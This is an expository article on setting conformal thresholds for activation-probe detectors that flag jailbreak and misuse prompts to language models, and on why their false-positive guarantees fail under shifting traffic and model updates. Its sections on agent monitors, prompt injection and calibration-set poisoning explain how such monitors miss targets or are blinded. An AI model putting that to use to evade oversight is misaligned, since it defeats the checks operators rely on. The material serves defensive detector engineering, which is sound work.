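# Conformal Thresholds for Activation-Based Misuse Detectors When Exchangeability Fails

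## What does a conformal threshold promise about false positives?

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to prevent serious misuse, such as attacking computer networks or making weapons. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusals. Many companies therefore add a detector that checks each incoming prompt.

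One low-compute design calculates a score from the model's internal states while the model processes a prompt, and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more benign prompts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts flagged, and the detection rate is the share of jailbreak prompts flagged. Benign prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so an operator usually has to choose an acceptable FPR first. With one attack in every 10,000 prompts, an FPR of 1% produces about 100 false flags for each attack, whether or not the detector catches the attack.

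Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate, however good or bad the model is. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to papers by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others from 1998 and 1999. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, followed in 2002. To apply it to a misuse detector, the operator picks a target false positive rate α, collects a calibration set of benign prompts, and uses their scores to set the threshold. On average, the detector then flags at most a share α of new benign prompts.

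The false-positive guarantee requires new benign prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, which means, roughly, that shuffling them all together would not change their joint distribution. Live traffic may not meet this condition. The two main remedies are to reweight the calibration prompts to resemble current traffic and to continually adjust the threshold as errors come in.

### From a prompt to a flag

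A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a weight and adds the results to get one value per token. It then averages these values over the prompt, adds a constant, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights so that attacks score high and benign prompts score low. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the hidden states to answer the prompt.

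Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed prompts, and they say their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Plain averaging did badly on long inputs, because a harmful request buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code hardly moves the average. Their final design computes a weighted average within every ten-token window and uses the highest one as the score. The architecture makes no difference to setting a threshold, because the probe still gives each prompt a single score, and the operator can intervene if that score exceeds the threshold.

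They did not choose that threshold by a conformal rule. Kramár and colleagues took the value that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False positives on ordinary traffic had weight 50, missed attacks weight 5, and false positives on "hard negatives" weight 2. (Hard negatives are benign security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a famous breach.) Their validation data held only ordinary benign prompts and short attacks, so in practice the threshold minimised

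(50 × FPR + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55.

One extra percentage point of false positives therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The reasoning was that attacks are very rare and that the detector should almost never flag an ordinary prompt.

This is a sensible way to balance false positives against missed attacks, but it doesn't set a target FPR. If a probe separates attacks from benign prompts poorly, the best compromise may accept more false positives. Across the probes the team compared, the same procedure produced test FPRs on short benign prompts ranging from 0.1% to 1.9%. A conformal threshold instead holds the FPR at the target, and the detection rate then depends on the probe's quality.

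### The split conformal rule

Take n benign prompts that played no part in training the probe, score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Compute

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The k-th smallest score is the threshold, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it.

With n = 200 and α = 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 190.95, so k = 191. Nine of the 200 calibration prompts lie above the threshold, assuming that no two scores are equal. The expected FPR on new benign prompts is 10/201, or just under 5%. Setting the threshold at the 190th score, so that exactly 5% of the calibration prompts lie above it, would give an expected FPR of 11/201, about 5.5%, which misses the target. The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new prompt, and the guarantee would not hold without it.

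A lower target false positive rate requires a larger calibration set. For α = 1% and n = 99, the formula gives k = 99, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. With 98 prompts, k is still 99, but there are only 98 scores. The threshold is then infinite by convention, so the detector satisfies any limit on false positives but is useless because it flags nothing. In general, a finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 prompts.

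The same rule can be stated as a conformal p-value, which is convenient when prompts arrive one at a time. The p-value of a new prompt is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration prompts that score at least as high as the new one. The detector flags the prompt if the p-value is α or less. In the example with 200 calibration prompts, a new prompt with k = 9 has a p-value of 10/201, so the detector flags it. With k = 10, the p-value is 11/201 and the prompt passes.

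Most conformal papers state their results as coverage, the share of cases that fall inside an accepted region. For a misuse detector, the accepted region is all scores at or below the threshold. Coverage is then the share of benign prompts the detector lets through, and the FPR is one minus coverage.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is mostly counting. Suppose the probe is fixed and we add one new benign prompt to the n calibration prompts. Assume for now that all n + 1 scores differ. The detector flags the new prompt exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below its score, which means the new prompt ranks k + 1 or higher when all n + 1 scores are ordered from lowest to highest. This step holds regardless of how the scores were generated.

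The next step is the one that uses exchangeability. If the joint distribution of the n + 1 prompts does not depend on their order, the new prompt is exactly as likely as any calibration prompt to hold a given rank. One of the n + 1 prompts must hold it, so each does so with probability 1/(n + 1). There are n + 1 − k ranks above k, and therefore

expected FPR = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality follows because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Without ties, rounding lowers the expected FPR below α by less than 1/(n + 1).

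The false positive guarantee still holds when scores are tied, as long as the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. At most n + 1 − k of the n + 1 scores can be strictly above the k-th smallest, so the equality becomes an upper bound. Many ties can make the detector flag far fewer prompts than the operator was prepared to accept, for instance if the software rounds scores to two decimals and many benign prompts share the threshold value.

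The argument does not depend on the probe's quality, the shape of the score distribution, or a large n, but it does require the probe to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration scores. A probe trained on the calibration prompts would tend to give them lower scores than it gives to fresh benign prompts, so the threshold would be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee also fails if one picks the better of two models by their error on the calibration set. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This is not a problem for their own procedure, which claims no guarantee, but adding a conformal threshold to such a probe would require a fresh batch of benign prompts.

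### What exchangeability asks for

The usual way to get exchangeable prompts is to draw each one independently from the same fixed distribution. The probability of a sequence is then the product of each prompt's probability under that distribution, so reordering the prompts doesn't change it.

Exchangeable prompts need not be independent. Suppose an operator draws 201 prompts at random from a stored log without replacement. Each draw changes the odds for the next, so the prompts are not independent, but every order of the 201 is equally likely. Pólya's urn is a classical example. It starts with one red and one blue marble, and each marble drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After a red draw, the chance of a second red is 2/3 instead of 1/2, so the draws are dependent. But red-then-blue and blue-then-red each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

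If an operator randomly splits a stored log into a calibration part and a test part, the two parts are exchangeable by construction. The measured FPR will be near the target for any log, apart from sampling noise, so this test checks the code but not whether next week's prompts are exchangeable with the logged ones. To check that, the operator has to calibrate on earlier prompts and test on later ones.

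### One calibration set

The guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new prompt. An operator has only one calibration set and uses the threshold computed from it. The realised FPR, which is the FPR of that threshold over an endless stream of benign prompts, can be higher or lower than the average.

If the scores are independent and free of ties, the realised FPR follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. The conformal rule uses only ranks, so each score can be replaced by the share of benign traffic that scores higher. Those shares behave like n independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the realised FPR is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest of them, which has this Beta distribution. With n = 200 and α = 5%, the distribution is Beta(10, 191), with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly 45% of calibration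 sets give a threshold whose realised FPR is above 5%. The spread shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts. The spread is worst when the calibration set is just large enough for a finite threshold. With 99 prompts and a 1% target, about one set in seven gives a realised FPR above 2%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the target needs a stricter threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out this version for monitors of language-model agents, systems in which a model acts through software tools. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the threshold moves from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest, and the average FPR drops to about 2.5%. The minimum size of the calibration set also rises, from 19 prompts to 59 for a 5% target and from 99 to 299 for a 1% target.

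| Target rate | Calibration prompts | k | Average FPR | Standard deviation of realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 191 | 4.98% | 1.53 points |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 1.00% | 0.99 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 991 | 1.00% | 0.31 points |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 | 0.10% | 0.10 points |

These figures require the data to be independent, not just exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the calibration quantiles must converge to the true ones, which exchangeability does not guarantee. So 200 prompts from five users may carry little more information than five prompts.

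### What the guarantee leaves open

The rule sets the threshold without using any jailbreaks, so it doesn't guarantee a detection rate. A probe that gave every prompt a random score would meet the false-positive guarantee but catch jailbreaks only as often as it flags benign prompts. Even a probe that ranks prompts well can fail at a strict threshold; one of Gao's monitors caught none of 38 unsafe cases at its 5% setting.

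The guarantee also does not hold for each group of users separately. If 90% of benign traffic is everyday chat and 10% comes from security professionals, an overall FPR of 5% could mean 2% for the first group and 32% for the second. Any single threshold is likely to produce differences like this. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short benign coding prompts, 6.7% of benign security requests, and 11.5% of benign multi-turn conversations about security. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the groups are known in advance, calibrating a separate threshold on each group's own prompts restores the guarantee for every group. With a 1% target, each group then needs at least 99 calibration prompts. This method cannot extend the guarantee to individual prompts, because a fixed probe gives the same prompt the same score each time, and a harmless question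 that is flagged once will be flagged again whenever it is repeated.

The share of benign prompts flagged can also vary from hour to hour. Even if the traffic doesn't change and the realised FPR is exactly 5%, an hour with 100 benign prompts will produce five false flags only on average, and eight would not be unusual. If the mix of users differs between night and day, the FPR in some hours can stay well above the target for as long as that pattern lasts, with lower rates in other hours offsetting it in the average.

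The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, whereas users tend to experience false flags over a whole conversation. At an FPR of 5% per prompt, ten benign prompts have a 40% chance of producing at least one false flag if the errors are independent. Gao argues that the operator should first decide which unit an alarm affects, such as a prompt or a conversation, and then calibrate on that unit. For conversations, the calibration score is the highest score in each benign conversation. The same proof then applies, with conversations in place of prompts.

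Because calibration uses only benign prompts, a new jailbreak does not break the guarantee. The detection rate may collapse, but the scores of benign prompts do not change, so the FPR does not either. Attacks can affect the FPR only indirectly, when unnoticed jailbreaks in the calibration set have high scores that raise the threshold. In the example with 200 prompts, nine hidden jailbreaks at the top of the list would make the threshold equal to the highest truly benign score. The detector would then flag only about 0.5% of benign prompts, but it would also miss many more attacks than the operator intended.

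A change in benign traffic does break the guarantee. A product launch, a new language, longer prompts or a wave of students starting a security course can all raise the scores of harmless prompts, and the rank argument then no longer applies. Gao's thresholds, set for 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0% on test cases. The problem can arise even with plenty of prompts. The Gemini validation set held 8,283 ordinary benign prompts, enough for a conformal target of 0.1%. None of them related to coding, while the benign prompts in the short-prompt test set were all about coding, a difference the team chose to make the test harder. A conformal threshold from that validation set would have a valid guarantee for more non-coding prompts of the same kind, but not for the coding prompts.

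## How far do real false-positive rates stray from the target?

An operator can compute a conformal threshold correctly and still flag far more benign prompts than intended, because the live prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration prompts. The calibration prompts may come from a different kind of user, users may change what they ask for over the months, prompts from one user or task may depend on each other, or an update to the language model may change the probe's score for the same prompt. Researchers found false-positive rates many times the target both when they tested activation probes on unfamiliar prompts and when they tested them after model updates. The evidence on gradual drift in benign prompts is thinner and comes mostly from malware detection.

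### Benign prompts from a different source

People rarely write to chatbots in the form of the tidy, clearly harmless instructions found in public collections, which are a convenient source of calibration prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference affects false-positive rates. They set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts that real users sent to chatbots.

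The table shows the false-positive rates of five detectors on ToxicChat, where the target was 5%. The linear probe was trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. MTK finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among 1,600 reference prompts at each layer and checks for unusual patterns in how the benign and malicious neighbours mix. GradSafe computes how training on the prompt would change the model's weights and compares this with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the hidden states for traces of refusal. Windowed perplexity, the baseline, measures only how improbable the text is.

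| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, the linear probe's FPR ranged from 15.2% to 25.6%. On each collection, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs had FPRs above the target, and the exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral. An operator who meant to flag one benign prompt in 20 with the linear probe would have flagged between one in eight and one in four.

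A threshold set from 200 prompts is imprecise, and testing on 500 prompts adds noise of about one percentage point, so some of these excesses could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the calibration and test prompts were exchangeable, the measured FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table exceed this bound, and the team reports that most pairs stay above it after a correction for multiple comparisons.

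The small calibration set does not explain the gap either. When the team calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, the FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak phrases also changed little, so a handful of obvious attacks among the supposedly benign prompts can't be the cause. The team used the plain empirical quantile, without the "+1" of the conformal rule, but with 200 prompts this adds only about half a percentage point to the expected FPR.

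The high false-positive rates are partly due to how the detectors were built. Of the 800 benign examples used to build MTK and the linear probe, 300 were Dolly prompts. The calibration prompts were different prompts from the same source, and they scored lower than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold. This doesn't fully explain the false positives, because windowed perplexity learns from no benign examples and still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat came closer to the target rate on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly did, but they didn't match it exactly.

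The four models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. But much of the mismatch is between the prompts in Dolly and those in real traffic, and using a newer model doesn't reduce it.

Detectors of other designs have the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports on a guardrail that checks AI agents' replies by text similarity. At its calibrated threshold, it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from the other. A true rate above about 1.6% would be unlikely to produce zero flags in 192 replies, so chance can't explain the increase.

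*Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text that a model will read. The study set thresholds for a 1% FPR on one source of benign text and applied them to others. One detector scored ordinary documents so high that keeping the FPR at 1% would have required a threshold of 1.0, the highest possible score. The study also found that all three new sources could be distinguished from the original almost perfectly, including one that the detectors handled well. A test that only detects a change in the prompts is therefore of little use for judging whether the threshold still works.

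The hardest benign prompts are those that closely resemble harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five activation-based detectors on 70 such prompts, each paired with a harmful counterpart. At unchanged thresholds, the detectors each flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70. No real traffic consists only of such prompts, but a small share is enough to push the FPR above a strict target. If they made up 5% of benign prompts and the detector flagged 80% of them, they alone would add four percentage points to the FPR.

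### Drift over months

The best way to measure drift would be to follow a provider's traffic month by month, but privacy restrictions keep most researchers from getting this data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) instead used public sources, combining 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat with 3,900 jailbreaks, all dated between February and December 2023. When they trained a text-based detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the next nine, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

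This drift is in the attacks, so it does not affect a false-positive guarantee. Piet and colleagues describe both error rates as still relatively low at the end, but a relatively low rate can be several times a target of 0.1%. An operator therefore can't tell from their result how long a strict threshold would keep false positives at its target.

Malware detection has the same structure, with harmless files in place of benign prompts. In one experiment, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a classifier on the first three months of a 14-month collection of files, fixed its threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and tested it on each later month separately. In two of those months, the actual FPR reached 0.35% and 0.62%.

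In the malware experiment, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the usual summary of a detector's quality, never fell below 0.9986, even though the FPR at one point was six times the target. The curve plots the detection rate against the FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 if every attack scores above every benign case. AUROC measures only this ranking, so it doesn't depend on the operator's threshold and can stay high when that threshold produces too many false positives.

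A sudden change can raise the false-positive rate far more than months of drift. Another experiment in the same study used a filter that flags suspicious files for closer analysis. It flagged 0.09% of benign files built with familiar tools, but 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar set of tools.

### Several prompts from one task

An operator can also miss the target by counting false positives per prompt instead of per task. If errors are independent and the FPR is 5% per prompt, the chance of at least one false flag is 40% in ten benign prompts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% in 20. Gao points out that dependence between the prompts can move the figure for ten anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if the false flags always occur together, so that a task has either ten or none, and 50% if no task ever has more than one. The FPR per prompt is the same in all these cases, so an operator can't use it alone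 to predict how many tasks will be interrupted.

All of this can happen even when prompts are exchangeable. The mistake is treating a guarantee about prompts as a guarantee about tasks. Calibrating on whole tasks corrects this only if the tasks are exchangeable.

Gao's test on AgentDojo used tasks as the unit and still missed the target false-positive rate. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an AI agent reads through its tools. An agent based on the model Qwen2.5-7B tried each case ten times. Just after the agent read the planted instruction, a monitor used the agent's hidden states to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Attempts in which the agent did not carry it out counted as safe, and a case counted as a false alarm if at least one of its safe attempts scored above the threshold.

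The threshold was the fifth-highest score from 100 calibration cases. It should have flagged about 5% of new cases on average and, with 95% confidence, no more than 8.9%. In the test it flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. A monitor given only the visible text flagged 15 of 75, or 20.0%, as did the two monitors combined. If the calibration and test cases had come independently from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets involved different user tasks, which probably explains the mismatch.

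Gao labels the test as insufficiently supported because only 38 cases contained an unsafe attempt, and the plan fixed in advance required 40. That shortfall matters more for the detection rate than for the FPR, which is based on the 75 cases with a safe attempt. The result also depends on counting ten attempts per case, which is a more serious problem. A later reanalysis used only the first one, three or five attempts and set a new threshold each time. The text-only and combined monitors then had FPRs between 8.8% and 12.7%, close to the 10% limit, although such cautious thresholds should have kept them well below it.

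False-positive rates also stayed under the same 10% limit in two of Gao's other tests. A probe for high-stakes requests flagged 2.0% of negative cases, and a probe that predicted refusals flagged 8.7%. The 2.0% rate is still somewhat off target, because a lower threshold would have caught more high-stakes requests while staying within the limit.

Dependence within tasks also makes a dataset look larger than it is. The 602 scored model requests in the AgentDojo test came from only 82 cases. Errors can cluster as well. At the stricter 5% setting, the text-only monitor had an overall FPR of 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the FPR was 14.3%.

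### A new model behind the same threshold

When an operator updates the language model but keeps the old probe and threshold, the calibration scores come from the old model and the live scores come from the new one, so the scores are not exchangeable even if the prompts are.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes mostly survived quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Fine-tuning a small number of weights often made probes stale. The hidden states usually still contained the information the probe needed, but the probe's fixed weights no longer lined up with it. But Duan judged staleness by AUROC, which doesn't show whether the threshold still gives the intended FPR.

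Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the false-positive rate (FPR) of probes after a model update. They trained linear probes on one version of a model, set thresholds for a 1% FPR on 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to another version. Their 18 main comparisons covered 16 updates of open models with up to nine billion parameters, with two of the updates also tested on a second dataset. To reduce noise, they redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

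The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that comparison, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and it changed by no more than that in any other comparison. After the same update, a probe on one of the middle layers flagged 48.0% of a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 5.3%.

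After the instruction-tuned Mistral model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts flagged also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The FPR can move this far while the ranking stays the same. If benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold for a 1% FPR lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update then raises every score, benign and harmful alike, by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean and the FPR rises to about 15%. The AUROC does not change because the prompts keep the same order. The same shift would raise a 0.1% FPR to about 3.7%, which is 37 times the target, so the FPR overshoots stricter targets by a larger factor.

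Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Shire and Kim reconstructed the new FPR from the mean and spread of the updated model's benign scores. In 90.5% of 63 comparisons, covering several layers of each model, the reconstructed change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one. Among the 22 comparisons where the FPR had changed substantially, the share was 77%. This method can explain the failures only after the fact, because it needs scores from the updated model.

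Their measurements also show larger relative changes in the FPR at the stricter target. In the Mistral comparison with the largest rise, the FPR grew by an average factor of 17.4 with a 1% target and 5.2 with a 5% target. The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons at the 1% target and in five at the 5% target.

It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions. Few operators would make that swap while a detector was in use, and the instruction-tuned models in these tests read raw prompts without their usual chat format. In the second group, which mostly compared instruction-tuned releases or successive stages of training, the FPR at least doubled in two of nine comparisons, and the input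 format also changed in both. In four comparisons between late stages of training, the FPR changed by at most 22%. In a control, running the same model on two types of graphics processor made almost no difference.

A routine model update may well leave the threshold intact, but the operator has to measure the FPR to know. Across 156 comparisons covering many layers, an AUROC-based rule caught 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved. Running stored benign prompts through the new model and counting how many exceeded the threshold caught 93.6% of those cases, with false alarms in 11.4% of the other comparisons.

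### Setting the threshold again

The simplest repair leaves the probe unchanged and recomputes the threshold from benign prompts that match current traffic, scored with the current model. If these prompts are exchangeable with the live ones, the original proof applies to the new threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested on 500 others. MTK's FPR fell from 11.6–27.2% with the Dolly threshold to 3.2–5.4%. With a 1% target, the linear probe flagged 0.4–1.2% of benign prompts, and the rates for all 20 detector-model pairs were between 0.4% and 2.0%. With samples of this size, chance produces a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The detectors also miss more jailbreaks at the higher thresholds. Both sets of prompts came from the same collection, so the result confirms that the method works when exchangeability holds, but it doesn't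 show how long a new threshold would remain accurate.

Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold from the new scores. In the first group's nine comparisons, the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Fresh prompts from the same population gave 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. The procedure requires no new labels and only a single pass of 1,000 prompts through the model. But the operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores are no use.

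Duan proposed translating the new model's hidden states into the old model's terms so that the old probe would work on them, but an operator who does this still has to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried it with a standard regression method, the probe's ranking stayed good, but the FPR was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases they examined.

Rerunning stored prompts through the model corrects only for changes in the model. If the users have changed too, the operator needs new prompts, so rerunning the Dolly prompts would not have helped Tehabsim and colleagues. In the malware experiment, researchers retrained the classifier every month, which still relies on last month's files being representative of this month's. The FPR mostly stayed between 0.03% and 0.19%, around its 0.1% target, but reached 0.34% in one January.

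Live traffic provides current prompts, but it also contains attacks. Shire and Kim tested a shortcut that ignores labels and keeps the flagged share of all traffic constant across an update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target. The additional attacks took up most of the fixed flagged share, which raised the threshold and made the detector less sensitive.

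Someone who can add prompts to the calibration set can do more harm. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% target, about ten may lie above the threshold. Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts with the harmful ones that the probe scored highest, and these took all ten places above the threshold. The new threshold flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% with a clean calibration set.

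Contamination doesn't require a deliberate attacker. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts (0.27%) when they cleaned their WildChat sample, and they checked by hand only the prompts that had produced toxic output. If left in, these jailbreaks would raise the threshold somewhat at a 1% target. At a 0.1% target, they would more than fill the share of prompts allowed above the threshold if most of them scored higher than nearly all benign prompts.

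An operator therefore has to check the calibration prompts, especially the highest-scoring ones, because they determine the threshold. But if reviewers mistake suspicious-looking benign prompts for attacks and discard them, the threshold will be too low and the FPR too high. Checking is also a lot of work at strict targets, since Gao's formula requires at least 2,995 benign prompts for 95% confidence that the realised FPR is within a 0.1% target. An operator who can't collect and check that many after every change has to use older prompts, for example by weighting them to resemble current traffic.

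## When does reweighting the calibration prompts restore the guarantee?

An operator whose benign traffic has changed may have thousands of old, checked prompts and only a few new ones. With reweighting, the operator can still use the old prompts to set the threshold, giving more weight to those that best represent current traffic. If the operator knows exactly how much more or less common each kind of benign prompt has become, reweighting fully restores the false-positive guarantee. If the operator knows only that recent prompts are more representative than old ones, weighting by age limits the error but doesn't remove it, and the remaining error depends on how fast traffic changes. When the target false-positive rate is very low, both methods can need many more calibration prompts than the unweighted rule.

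Suppose a calibration set holds 900 instructions and 100 requests for fiction. The product then becomes popular with novelists, and fiction grows to half of benign traffic. Stories often involve crime and violence, so the probe tends to give these prompts higher scores.

| Kind of benign prompt | Share of calibration set | Share of current traffic | FPR at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 90% | 50% | 0.5% |
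| Fiction | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |

On the calibration mix, the FPR is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. On current traffic, it is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%. The FPR for each kind of prompt is unchanged, so the overall FPR has tripled only because the mix has changed.

### How much damage can a change do?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A score above the threshold is one such event, so for any fixed threshold,

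new FPR ≤ old FPR + total variation distance between old and new benign scores.

With a distance of 0.05, an FPR of 1% can rise to at most 6%. Some changes come close to this limit. If a new kind of benign prompt made up 5% of traffic and always scored above the threshold, the FPR would be 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%.

The distance adds to the FPR, so small changes in distance matter most when the target FPR is low. A distance of 0.001 is negligible next to a 5% target but could double an FPR of 0.1%.

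The FPR often rises much less than the limit allows. In the fiction example, the two mixes of prompts are 0.4 apart, so the FPR could be up to 41%, but it rises only to 3%. The distance between scores can be much smaller than the distance between prompts, because very different prompts can have the same score. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress this difference for high-dimensional data in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, and text is an extreme case of such data.

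If no kind of benign prompt has become more than B times as common, the new FPR is also at most B times the old one. In the example, fiction has become five times as common, so the limit is 5%. An operator who knows only B can calibrate to a target of α/B, here 0.2%, and the FPR on current traffic will stay within 1% on average. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, credits a rule of this kind to Park and colleagues and notes that it typically leaves the error rate far below the target. In the example, the FPR would be about 0.6% if the detector still flagged fiction 11 times as often as instructions.

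The operator could instead subtract the total variation distance from the target and calibrate to the difference. This doesn't work for a 1% target if the distance is 0.05, because the distance is larger than the target.

### Weighting prompts by age

A calibration log may span months, and its oldest prompts are often the least like today's. Barber and colleagues let the operator give each calibration prompt a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, while the new prompt has weight 1. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

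share of calibration prompt i = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

share of the new prompt = 1 / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the calibration prompts scoring at or below it have a combined share of the weight of at least 1 − α. If all the calibration prompts together have a smaller share than that, the threshold is infinite. When every weight equals 1, this is the ordinary split conformal rule.

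For independent prompts and a fixed probe, the result of Barber and colleagues implies

expected FPR ≤ α + 2 × Σ (share of prompt i) × dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distribution of calibration prompt i and that of the new prompt. Prompts with large distances do little harm if their shares are small, which is why recent prompts should have more weight.

The proof swaps the new prompt with one of the n + 1 prompts, chosen at random with probability equal to its share. In any list, the prompts above the weighted threshold have a combined share of at most α, so a prompt chosen this way lies above the threshold with probability at most α. If swaps never changed the distribution of the list, the same limit would apply to the new prompt. A swap that changes the distribution can alter the probability by at most the total variation distance between the list's distributions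 before and after the swap. If the prompts are independent, this distance is at most 2dᵢ for a swap with prompt i.

The factor of 2 comes from letting each calibration prompt have its own distribution. If all calibration prompts come from one distribution and have equal weights, the simpler argument for a fixed threshold applies, and the expected FPR is at most α plus the distance.

If traffic turns out to be stable, all the distances are zero and the guarantee holds exactly for any choice of weights. The only drawback of reweighting is then a noisier threshold, because the older prompts contribute less.

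A common choice is to give the newest calibration prompt weight ρ, the next newest ρ², and so on, where ρ is a constant below 1. If the score distribution moves by at most ε from one prompt to the next, the FPR exceeds α by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 0.99 and the distribution moves by at most 0.05 per 1,000 prompts, the excess is at most one percentage point. After a sudden change, the excess is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of calibration prompts collected since then. With ρ = 0.99, this limit falls below one percentage point after 459 prompts.

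Barber and colleagues tested the 0.99 weights on prediction intervals with a target error rate of 10%. In a simulation with two sudden changes, the average error rate was 16.5% without weights and 11.6% with them. Under gradual drift, the rates were 16.2% and 11.2%, and on two and a half years of Australian electricity data they were 14.8% and 11.0%.

Reweighting works less well when all the calibration prompts are quite different from the new ones. In a test on US election results, the calibration data came from counties in the Eastern time zone, and the predictions covered the rest of the country. Giving more weight to calibration counties that were demographically similar to those being predicted reduced the error rate from 25.7% to 18.0%, still well above the 10% target.

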